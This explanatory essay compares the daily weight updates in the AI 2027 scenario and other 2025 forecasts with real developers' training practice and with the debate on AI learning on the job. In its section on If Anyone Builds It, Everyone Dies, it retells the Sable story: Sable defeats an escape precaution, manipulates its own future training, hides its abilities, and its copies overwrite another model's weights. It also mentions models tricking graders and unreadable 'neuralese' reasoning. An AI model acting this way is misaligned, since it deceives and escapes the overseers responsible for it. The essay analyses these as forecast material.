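# Continuous training in 2025 AI scenarios, compared with what developers did in 2025 and 2026

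## What is continuous training, and how are AI models usually updated?

Continuous training means repeatedly updating an AI agent's weights while the agent is in use, with no final version planned. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers normally train a model, stop changing its weights, test it, put it into use, and later replace it with another version.

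*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a company whose agent, Agent-2, receives new weights every day. Four of the five authors work at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who earlier did governance research at OpenAI. *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, which describes one path through the coming years and is as plausible as its writers could make it at that level of detail. Many of the details are individually unlikely. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that its fictional AIs end up with. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, but their median dates were somewhat later because they left a lot of probability for distant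 years.

### From base model to fixed weights

A neural network starts out as layers of connected units with random numbers on the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages that turn this into a product. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. Then comes pre-training. For a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every possible next fragment. The training program compares those probabilities with the fragment that really came next, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it moves every weight a tiny way in the better direction:

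new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Here the slope is how fast the error grows as that one weight increases. Pre-training produces a base model by repeating the step over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A base model only continues text. Given the request "fix the bug in this function", it may well write three more requests like it, since lists of requests are common on the internet. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model similarly treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

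Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions with good responses. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program changes the weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The scores can be based on human judgement. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network trains on thousands of these rankings until it can predict them. Its predictions then serve as the score. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring, for instance by running software tests and counting how many pass. Both fine-tuning and RL make many small changes to the same weights, as in the formula above.

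Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and one checkpoint becomes the model that people use. Several released versions can come from one base model. The developer then connects the chosen model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and tools, and deploys the whole system. Deployment can also be internal, which means the developer uses the model for its own work, whether or not the public has access.

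### Why a conversation leaves the weights alone

Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, runs only the first half of the training procedure. The network uses its weights to turn the input text into probabilities for the next fragment, and software picks one. No step compares the output with a right answer or adjusts the weights, so they are identical after the conversation. Praising a chatbot for a good answer therefore has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

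Models do pick up information within a conversation. A coding agent that is told the company indents its code with tabs will probably still be using tabs an hour later, because the software resends the earlier conversation with each new request, up to a limit called the context window. A new session starts without that text. To carry information between sessions, products with a "memory" feature store text in a separate database and add the relevant pieces to later inputs.

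Conversations can affect the weights of later models, but slowly. Developers gather feedback from users, and some of it can end up in training data. A complaint made in March might affect the weights of the newer version that customers use in September.

Making small updates to a model's weights after every chat is difficult, partly because new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on training models from feedback on their deployed work, cites evidence that larger language models forget more. Trainers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by freezing the main weights and training a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Developers can update a model without retraining it on everything it has already learned, contrary to Transformer's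 claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning, in which capabilities build up over successive rounds of training without repeating the pre-training.

Training on user feedback is another difficulty. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily push the model towards racism, and even well-meaning users would probably gradually erode its original training.

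*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, argues that the main obstacle is lost certification rather than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, a red-team review (in which testers attack the model to find its faults) and, increasingly, outside approval. These all apply to one specific set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, so they no longer describe the model in use once those weights change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, also say that every update requires a new round of safety evaluation. They work for a company that makes memory software, an alternative to updating weights, so they have a reason to stress this point.

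The testing argument still seems right, but it applies mostly to models released to customers. A developer that keeps an agent in house has no customers whose integration tests an update could invalidate, and it could choose to run less thorough checks between updates. The agents that never stop training in the 2025 scenarios are in-house agents. So the argument is better at explaining how developers update public models than at ruling out the scenarios.

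*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, describes providers updating model weights centrally in cycles of weeks to months. That figure is a general description, not a count of releases.

### Continuous, online and continual

Three similar terms are often confused. Continuous training, defined above, is a schedule. Online learning is a way of handling data, in which weights are updated from new data as they arrive rather than from a fixed dataset gathered beforehand. *CLaaS* defines it more strictly, requiring that the learner draw each observation from the stream only once. Continual learning is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills without losing earlier ones, by whatever technique.

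Suppose a software firm wants a coding agent to learn its code base, including which module handles payments, which tests fail for no clear reason, and which old functions nobody should change.

The developer could retrain the model every quarter on the firm's code and documentation, test the result and swap it in. The weights would stay fixed between updates, so if the firm rewrote its payments module in week two, the model wouldn't be trained on the new code until the end of the quarter.

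The model could update daily. Each night, a training run would adjust its weights using the day's work, including fixes the firm's engineers accepted and ones they rejected. The engineers would find a slightly different model every morning, and the next night's run would start from that one.

The agent could instead keep notes. After a task, it might write "renaming this table breaks the invoices; run the billing tests first". In later sessions, it searches the notes and loads the relevant ones. This raised success rates in Tablan and colleagues' experiments without changing the model's weights.

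| How the agent learns the code base | Do the weights change? | Continuous training? | Online learning? | Continual learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | Four times a year | No | No | Only if old skills survive each round |
| Daily update | Every night | Yes, if no final version is planned | Yes, in daily batches | Only if old skills survive each night |
| Saved notes | Never | No | No | Yes, as far as the notes stay accurate and the agent finds them |

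People often misunderstand the last column. Nightly training doesn't guarantee continual learning, because an agent can get better at the payments module every night while getting worse at a programming language the firm rarely uses. An agent with frozen weights can also keep improving at its job for months if it has good notes.

Online learning and continuous training can also occur separately. A developer could train an agent on a live stream of work for two weeks and then freeze it permanently, which would be online learning with a final version. The developer could instead do continuous training without online learning by taking an agent that is already in use and training it every night, indefinitely, on one large archive of old exercises.

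Publications use "continuous learning" and "continual learning" inconsistently. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) uses "continuous learning" for the ability that most researchers call continual learning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* uses "continual learning" for a provider's periodic updates to a small share of the weights. Some designs also fall between keeping notes and updating the main model's weights. According to Transformer, Google's Titans has a small memory module that changes its own weights in real time, while its large core model stays frozen. A claim that a system "learns continuously" could mean any of these.

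### Five features to check separately

An agent like Agent-2 combines several properties, and each of them can be true or false of a real developer on its own.

1. The same weights are carried forward. Tuesday's training starts from Monday's weights, so whatever Monday's training put there, wanted or unwanted, is still there unless something overwrites it. A developer that starts afresh from a new base model breaks this chain. Going back to the old base model and redoing the post-training breaks it too, at least for everything that post-training had added.

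2. New weights replace old ones at short intervals. This is a matter of degree. Agent-2's interval is a day, and a developer that updates monthly is closer to it than one that updates yearly.

3. The training data come from the agent's own work. Some care is needed here, because in reinforcement learning a model always trains on its own attempts. What matters is whether those attempts were exercises that the developer set up for training or real tasks that somebody wanted done.

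4. No end or interruption is planned. This concerns intentions, so the record can mislead in both directions. A run that the developer meant to continue indefinitely may stop because of an accident, and a string of separate runs, each with its own planned end, may follow one another without a gap.

5. The newest weights do the company's internal research. The developer puts its most recent version to work on building the next one, possibly long before any customer sees it.

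Transformer offers social media feeds as a rough existing example of AI that learns continuously. The feeds adjust to users' behaviour in real time, using data from their own operation, but they do no research for the companies that run them. A developer might also use records of its old agent's work as part of the training data for a new base model, though that model's weights would start again from random numbers.

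In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights with the usual training tools switched off. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The problems were practice material, and unlike an agent that never stops learning, the model began every session from its original weights, so it carried no gain forward.

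Internal research may be the easiest feature to have without the others. A company can give its newest model to its own researchers the day training ends and let it write experiment code for half a year without changing its weights. Internal research is also among the hardest features for outsiders to confirm because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public and policymakers know particularly little about the systems that AI companies use only in house.

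## What did AI 2027 predict about training that never finishes?

The developer in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of agents, Agent-0 to Agent-5, and hands over more and more of its own research to them. It also updates their weights increasingly often, reaching daily updates by January 2027.

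### From frequent to daily updates

In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI 2027 adds that "finishes training" is "a bit of a misnomer" by this point, because developers frequently train their models on additional data or partially retrain them to patch weaknesses. For example, if a model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice material in those languages and trains the model on it. OpenBrain also writes a course that teaches the model to use Slack, an office chat program, so that it fits into the company's routines.

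This claim would be hard to prove wrong, because "frequently" could mean every week or every quarter. A developer that made three successive versions from one base model in a year would probably satisfy it.

In early 2026 OpenBrain uses a steadily improving Agent-1 for its own research. This speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%, so a week of work with AI improves training methods as much as a week and a half without it. The figure includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments but leaves out progress from buying more chips. OpenBrain also releases Agent-1 to the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that they expect the company to release models more often than every eight months and that they skipped the incremental releases for brevity, so the name Agent-1 already covers several sets of weights.

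The big change comes in January 2027, in a chapter called "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, and is post-training it on material from three sources:

- Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models produce. OpenBrain filters it for quality, for example by rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the company keeps only those that pass a check.
- Recordings of people solving long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues budget for about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or roughly $4 billion a year.
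- Reinforcement learning, almost without a break, on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-2 every day with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the model as "built to never really finish training". They qualify this slightly, calling the reinforcement learning "almost" continuous and saying that Agent-2 is "effectively" doing online learning, a term they put in quotation marks.

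AI 2027 doesn't quite support the idea that Agent-2 learns from the research it does for OpenBrain. The tasks it lists look like exercises that OpenBrain set up for training, and the data that the previous day's model generated could consist entirely of attempts at those exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues first mention training on real AI research for Agent-4, which still does most of its training in simulations.

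The daily updates stay inside the company. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, officially because of its dangerous abilities. A footnote adds that further post-training is still producing such good results that the company sees no particular reason to stop and sell a product. Releasing a model often takes a few months anyway, partly because of red-teaming. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no test that each day's weights must pass before the research teams get them. They later write that "months of testing" reveal Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses, but they don't explain how the testers deal with a model that keeps changing.

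A day's update would be very large by current standards. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by one of the scenario's five writers, estimated that the leading company would have about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to spend in the first quarter of 2027. He assigned 30% of that to training runs, and 90% of the training to post-training. Spread over 90 days, that comes to

2 × 10²⁸ × 0.30 × 0.90 ÷ 90 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations a day.

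Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On these figures, OpenBrain would use about three times that much computing every day to train Agent-2.

### Three datacenters to make data, two to train

By March 2027 OpenBrain has divided the work between five huge datacenters. Copies of Agent-2 run day and night in three of them, producing synthetic training data, and the other two update the weights. The scenario doesn't spell out the cycle, but put together from the January and March chapters it would go roughly like this:

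1. Thousands of copies of the current Agent-2 attempt tasks in the three data-producing centers.
2. Software and other models score the attempts and throw out the poor ones.
3. The two training centers start from the current weights and adjust them using the attempts that remain.
4. The new weights go back to the first three centers, and the copies there start again as a slightly better model.

The last step makes the model's weights harder to protect. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. To prevent another theft, OpenBrain closes most of its external connections. It keeps the fast links between training sites open, with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption, because those sites have to exchange weights quickly. A company that trained one model for months and then froze it could cut those links when the training ended.

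I would not read much into the exact ratio of three to two.

In Dean's breakdown for the first quarter of 2027, 27% of the company's computing goes to synthetic data and 30% to training runs, which is close to even. Both accounts could be true if the sites differ in size, but the split looks more like an illustration than the result of a calculation.

### Which claims were due by December 2026

The table compares the training claims with the five features that make up an agent like Agent-2. The claims dated April 2026 and "throughout 2027" come from Dean, and the rest come from the scenario and its appendices.

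| Claim | Scenario date | Features it asserts | Due by 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 gets frequent updates and partial retraining after it "finishes" | Late 2025 | Weights carried forward; short intervals, with no number given | Yes |
| An improving Agent-1 does internal research | Early 2026 | Newest weights do the research; weights carried forward | Yes |
| Releases come more often than every eight months | Early 2026 | Short intervals, for public versions | Yes |
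| Training of a much larger model, Agent-2, begins | April 2026 | None | Yes |
| Agent-2 gets new weights every day, trained on the previous version's data | January 2027 | Weights carried forward; short intervals; no planned end; newest weights do the research. Data from real work is unclear | No |
| No large pre-training runs | Throughout 2027 | Weights carried forward | No |
| Three datacenters make data and two update the weights | March 2027 | Weights carried forward; short intervals | No |
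| Near-continuous reinforcement learning replaces new giant runs | June 2027 | Weights carried forward; no planned end | No |
| Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and trains partly on real research | September 2027 | Weights carried forward; some data from real work | No |

The AI 2027 predictions that had come due by early December 2026 were modest. They said that a company would update its models often and use the latest one internally, which it could do while still making separate versions. AI 2027 dates everything distinctive about Agent-2 to January 2027 or later, so its prediction of daily updates can't yet be counted as failed, even if no developer was doing anything like that in early December 2026.

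This claim is better tested by how developers train AIs that reach a given level of ability than by what they do on a given date. By January 2027 in the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and it triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. If real AIs reached that level in 2029 and their developers were updating them daily, Kokotajlo and colleagues would have been right about the training and wrong about the date. The training claim would have failed, whatever the year, if developers were still training, freezing and replacing AIs at that level.

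### How a model that never finishes gets a successor

Agent-2 never finishes learning, and yet two months later OpenBrain has Agent-3. Dean even gave Agent-2's training an end date:

| Agent | Training period | Training computing (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | a further 1 × 10²⁸ |
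| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | a further 1 × 10²⁸ |

Agent-2 is a new and much larger model than Agent-1, with its own pre-training. Dean expected no large pre-training runs in 2027, when almost all training would be post-training of the big model from 2026. He wrote that companies would deploy new checkpoints of their largest model while continuously post-training it. Agent-3 and Agent-4 therefore seem to be later stages of Agent-2 under new names. Similarly, software teams may build a fresh copy of a program every night but change the version number only after adding something big.

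AI 2027 names the model Agent-3 because of two additions. These are iterated distillation and amplification, which is a way of making training data, and what Kokotajlo and colleagues call neuralese. Present-day models reason at length by writing text and reading it back, and each fragment of text carries only about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, the model would instead pass long lists of numbers back to itself, which could carry over 1,000 times as much. Its long-term memory would also consist of such numbers, and humans would find both hard to read.

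The shift towards post-training helps make neuralese worthwhile. During pre-training, an ordinary network can predict every fragment of a known sentence at once, because the earlier fragments are already there. A neuralese model has to work through them one at a time, since each step needs numbers from the previous one, and this wastes a lot of chip time. AI 2027 predicts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and post-training will make up a larger share of training.

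In June 2027, when Agent-3's work has made computing power the main bottleneck, OpenBrain chooses near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant training runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, with the same pre-training, and undergoes a huge program of online training with new exercises and better learning algorithms. Agent-5 also comes from Agent-4's weights, much of which Agent-4 rewrites as readable computer code.

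OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, keeps separate versions of its agents, as real developers do. Agent-2 helps humans supervise Agent-3, and Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. When Agent-4 comes under suspicion, the safety team wants to shelve it and bring Agent-3 back. None of this would be possible if OpenBrain had only one ever-changing model. OpenBrain differs from real developers in how often its newest version changes and in how much each new agent inherits from the last.

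One footnote in AI 2027 fits badly with this account. It describes Agent-4 as a new architecture that did well in small trials and that OpenBrain then scaled up, so that it "now takes a large subset of the project cluster around 3 weeks to train". That sounds like a new model with a training run that ends, rather than a copy of Agent-3 that keeps learning. Perhaps three weeks of intensive training turn the copy into a usable Agent-4, and the updates continue afterwards. This would fit Dean's dates, which have Agent-4 in training until December although it is already at work in September. AI 2027 doesn't specify which is true. The difference affects the later plot, because only a copy would inherit Agent-3's faults directly.

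The three-week estimate also depends on a doubtful number. The footnote's calculation starts with a 30-year-old human, whose brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Agent-4 is 4,000 times less efficient, so it needs 4 × 10²⁷ operations to match one person's skills and 4 × 10²⁸ to gain the equivalent of ten lifetimes of knowledge. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the project has 100 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit), which together perform about 4 × 10²² operations a second. The whole cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, and half of it would take a little over three weeks.

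However, 100 million is Dean's forecast for the world's stock at the end of 2027. He expected the leading company to have an average of 12 million in the third quarter. With 12 million, the same training would take over three months, even if the company used every chip it had. The footnote's figure appears to be a mistake, and on Dean's numbers Agent-4 could not be trained from scratch in three weeks. Starting from a copy of Agent-3 fits better with his estimate for Agent-4, which is only a quarter of the footnote's total.

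### Turning costly work into training data

A model that trains on its own output needs a way to produce better output than usual, or it has nothing to learn from. In the scenario, the model produces this better output through a two-step method called iterated distillation and amplification.

Amplification means using far more computing on a problem than normal. The model can think for longer, use tools, consult other copies of itself, or make many attempts and have a checker pick the best. Amp(M₀) is the slow, compute-heavy system built this way around the original model, M₀.

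Distillation means training a new model, M₁, to reach the same results quickly and cheaply. Then the developer amplifies M₁ and repeats the process:

M₁ = Distill(Amp(M₀)), M₂ = Distill(Amp(M₁)), and so on.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the amplification step, it searched through many possible continuations of a game to find a strong move. Training then taught its network to favor such moves without the search, so the next search started with a better network.

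As an invented example of how this could work for coding, suppose a model solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 100 tries. If it makes 16 independent attempts at each problem and software tests reliably identify a correct one, it will solve about 15% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If training on those solutions raises the success rate of a single try to 5%, 16 attempts will solve about 56% of the problems in the next round (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The developer then has more good data to train on and can move on to harder problems.

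For Agent-3, the amplified work produces records of research attempts, labeled by whether they succeeded. OpenBrain trains the model on these records with improved forms of reinforcement learning, so that it reaches conclusions in a single step that once took it long thought.

All this depends on the checker. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that early versions of the method have worked for years mainly on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and code. They forecast that by early 2027 models will be good enough at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, to use it on many other tasks. This is a big assumption, because even a checker that is rarely wrong can accept more wrong answers than right ones. If the same model that is right once in 100 tries had a checker that accepted every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then for every 100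 attempts the checker would pass one correct answer and about five wrong ones. Over 80% of the accepted answers would be mistakes, and the training would reinforce them.

Research also gives feedback slowly, which is a problem for a daily training schedule. If an experiment takes three weeks to test an idea, the result can only enter the training data when the model that had the idea is about 20 versions old. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study, is hard to train because the feedback loops are longer and there is less data. In their scenario, Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, but humans still contribute judgment. OpenBrain tries to close the gap by having Agent-3 write new exercises in which a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and score higher the more impressive their research is, though some checker still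 has to decide what counts as impressive.

### How certain the authors were

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest. For those two years they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. In their scenario, AI speeds up AI research from 2027 on, so they adjusted the trends upwards by guesswork. They describe AIs going, during 2027, from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but they thought this could plausibly take anywhere from about ten weeks to about five years.

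Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and they scrapped it and started again more than once. Each chapter therefore depends on the ones before it. By the October 2027 chapter, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

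Dean called his estimates of chip production and of each company's share "uncertain but informed". But he described the section on how a company would divide its computing, which includes the end of large pre-training runs, as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

The daily updates fall in the later, less certain part of the scenario, and none of the straight lines is a trend in how often developers update weights. The fivefold range doesn't cover them either, because it applies to the speed of progress, not the method of training. Kokotajlo and colleagues were more careful about neuralese. They named other developments that could play the same role, such as artificial languages that humans can't easily read, and said that their story would be importantly different and more optimistic if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English. They didn't offer a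 similar alternative to daily updates, in which OpenBrain trains a model, freezes it and later replaces it.

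## What did other 2025 scenarios and forecasters assume about learning on the job?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's takeover story depends on far less training than the one in *AI 2027*. In their story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, whose way of thinking changes in a single night between two rounds of training.

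### Sable's night of mathematics

Galvanic has already finished training Sable when the night begins, according to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book. The company runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a 40-minute video of the story, quotes the book's figures. Sable reasons in neuralese, as Agent-3 does, with lists of 16,384 numbers. It produces 100 of these lists a second on each chip:

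100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 trillion lists.

If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable learns during the night. It has a long-term memory rather like a human's, and its parallel parts share what they learn. This is continual learning, although such a memory could work with or without changes to the weights. Sable eventually has so many thoughts about how to think that it reasons in something like a new language. As a result, one of Galvanic's precautions against escape fails, because Galvanic had checked its precautions on earlier models. Sable therefore becomes dangerous before the next round of training starts, in a way that Galvanic's checks didn't cover.

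Sable knows that Galvanic will update its weights the next day by training it on its answers to the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning tends to make everything in a successful attempt more likely, including parts that didn't help. So while solving a few of the problems, Sable repeats the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it holds back to avoid attention.

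This part of the plot requires Galvanic to keep the weights and train them once more on Sable's own output, but it doesn't require daily updates or open-ended training. Sable would have the same opportunity if a developer trained it, tried it out on hard problems and then did another round of post-training. Later in the book, Sable works through separate versions of itself. Its copies break into Galvanic and overwrite the weights of a smaller model the company is making from it, and it builds a version that specialises in biomedicine.

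In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. In AI in Context's video, Sable instead fine-tunes its own weights, reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, which makes it more like existing models. Since the writers were willing to change the method, the story isn't much use as a forecast of how often developers will update their models.

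*The future of AI* (2025), a set of five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations wrote for policymakers, includes one with no learning on the job. In that scenario, "Plateau", most AI chips are used for post-training by mid-2026, and software grades the models' attempts at tasks. Coding agents write much of this software, but every field needs its own grader, and the models often learn to trick the grader instead of doing the task. *AI 2027* is much more optimistic about automatic grading.

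In Plateau, the leading company bets on one last training run in early 2027, using five times as much compute as any public model so far. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better. In the other, it works reliably for long periods, and rivals copy the methods within months. Even in that ending, the breakthrough comes from training a new model rather than from an existing agent continuing to learn.

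### Patel's argument that models don't improve at work

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI models lacked ordinary employees' ability to learn on the job. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his show. He asked models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and write essays with him a passage at a time. These short, language-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that the models did not improve from there.

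Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they improve with practice, while a model keeps the abilities it came with. His editors noticed what his audience liked, thought about it and found better ways to work. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play however good the notes became.

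Patel considered several remedies. Reinforcement learning could teach a model one part of a job, but someone would have to build exercises for each part, which his editors had never needed. A smarter model might turn a little feedback into practice problems for itself, but Patel thought this sounded really hard and didn't know how well it would work for different kinds of tasks.

After about four bad paragraphs and a rewrite by Patel, a model could start making good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions and carries the summary forward, but it often undid improvements that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

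Patel concluded that there was no obvious way to add continuous online learning to existing models. He would take an even bet on 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An AI video editor, for example, would have to understand his channel and preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up invoices.

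Patel's weakest step is going from "no obvious method" to 2032. He defended the date by saying that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. But a problem without a known method could take two years or twenty to solve. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that this looked like the sort of limitation that is true until someone discovers a trick. Patel did say that his probability distributions were very wide, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was plausible by 2028.

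Patel also expected learning on the job to have enormous effects once it arrived. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But copies of an AI that learned at work could do different jobs and combine what they had learned, so that one AI was in effect learning every job in the world. He thought this AI might become a superintelligence fairly quickly, even without better algorithms. In *AI 2027*, the rapid progress comes from agents doing research inside one company, whereas Patel described agents working across the economy.

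### Is it a missing ability or a weak one?

The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thought much of the trouble was Patel's technique. Patel could start each session with a collection of his past rewrites. A programmer could leave a comment explaining why an improvement is there, so that the agent reads it before removing the improvement. Zvi also pointed out that employers spend years training people, some of whom aren't profitable for a long time, and few companies had put similar effort into a model for one job. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than both of Patel's.

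These suggestions might well have fixed the essays, but each one requires a person to notice what the model should remember. Patel's editors noticed for themselves what they needed to remember.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could do the same through reinforcement learning. He thought models were worse than people at two parts of this. They judge their own work less reliably, especially once they are trained to score well by their own judgement, and they learn much less from each example. He considered these differences of degree and thought models were improving at both.

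Models still learn from far more examples than people do. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads the equivalent of about 200 million tokens (fragments of text) before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. In reinforcement learning, models also attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise it once or twice.

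Greenblatt put a human lifetime of thought at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon. A model that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing could therefore fit over 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one run, and would almost immediately far surpass any human. He guessed that companies would fully automate AI research before they had a model that learned as efficiently as the best people.

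### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Patel in the comments on the essay, and Zvi quotes the reply in full. Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay. He expected a superhuman coder, which *AI 2027* defines as an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, around early 2028, and thought this roughly matched Patel's date for AI that can do taxes. They seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn on the job. Kokotajlo thought this was 50% likely by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did.

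He reasoned that superhuman coders would speed up the search for better algorithms. Companies would then automate the rest of AI research, which would speed up progress again. An innovation that intuitively seemed to belong in 2032 would instead arrive later in 2028.

Kokotajlo added that *AI 2027* depicts a gradual path, in which developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real work. He called this a "janky" solution for early 2027, with a more elegant one following by the middle of the year. His comment is more specific than the scenario, where it's unclear whether Agent-2 trains on any real work.

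Nightly fine-tuning wouldn't pass Patel's test by itself, because an agent that got new weights every morning could still need thousands of examples to learn what a new employee picks up from one remark. So *AI 2027*'s forecast of daily updates in 2027 and Patel's forecast of 2032 could both be right.

### Coding would have to come first

Kokotajlo's date depends on when automated coding arrives and on how much it speeds up the remaining research. Forecasters call this kind of speed-up "uplift". As a simplified test, suppose that learning on the job would take until the end of 2032 at the normal pace, and that research on it speeds up by a constant factor once coding is automatic:

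| Uplift to the remaining research | Learning on the job arrives, if automated coding comes at the start of 2028 | If automated coding comes at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Spring 2031 | Start of 2032 |
| 3 times | September 2029 | Start of 2031 |
| 5 times | End of 2028 | August 2030 |
| 10 times | Mid-2028 | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo's date requires an average uplift of about five. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which would put learning on the job in September 2029. He expected automating all of AI research to speed up progress further, so an average of five is possible on his assumptions, but only if that automation comes within months of automated coding. Even with an uplift of five, a two-year delay to automated coding would delay learning on the job by over a year and a half.

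His argument fails if coding agents need to learn on the job before they can replace engineers. On a long project, an agent might have to remember why the team rejected a design in March. If agents can't replace engineers without learning such things, there will be no superhuman coders to speed up the research that would let them learn on the job.

The evidence from 2025 somewhat supported Kokotajlo. Patel himself thought text summaries would be less brittle in software engineering than elsewhere, because so much of the work is text. Greenblatt noted that agents failed to match three hours of work by a human engineer, and thought this was typically because they were confused or bad at acting independently. But learning on the job matters little over three hours, so his observation doesn't show whether an agent could run a six-month project without it.

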